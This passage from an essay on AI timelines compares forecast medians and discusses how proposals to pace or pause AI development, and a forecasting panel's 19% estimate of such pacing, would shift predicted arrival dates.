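| 2050 | 85% | 68% | 51% |

The median is 2033 in the first forecast, about 2036 in the second and about 2049 in the third, although all three make the same assumptions about the technology.

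Using one q for every year is a simplification, because the danger accumulates. A 1% yearly risk of a civilisation-ending war removes about 3% of the chance of a route three years away, but about 40% for one fifty years away. Shared dangers therefore reduce the chances of genetics and emulation more than those of AI.

A deliberate slowdown would more likely delay AI than prevent it, and the length of the delay would depend on which proposal is adopted. In a post of 30 November, Amodei called for pacing AI development but described stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) disagrees and wants an immediate pause, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) make a milder proposal, under which companies would limit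 research on more capable AI to 15% of their computing from January 2027, compared with 64% in their example. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by one year.

TED-AI is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay TED-AI by at least a year. Oscar estimates that including this forecast moves the AI Futures Project's median dates seven to nine months later.

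A 19% chance of a delay of exactly one year would account for only about two months of that shift. This assumes that arrival is about equally likely in every month near the median, in which case the median moves by the average delay. The rest of the shift presumably comes from the other delays the panel considered, which ranged from one month to more than two years. The adjustment also assumes that pacing is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. Rapid progress might frighten governments into acting, but it would also leave them less time to agree, so the true shift could be larger or smaller.
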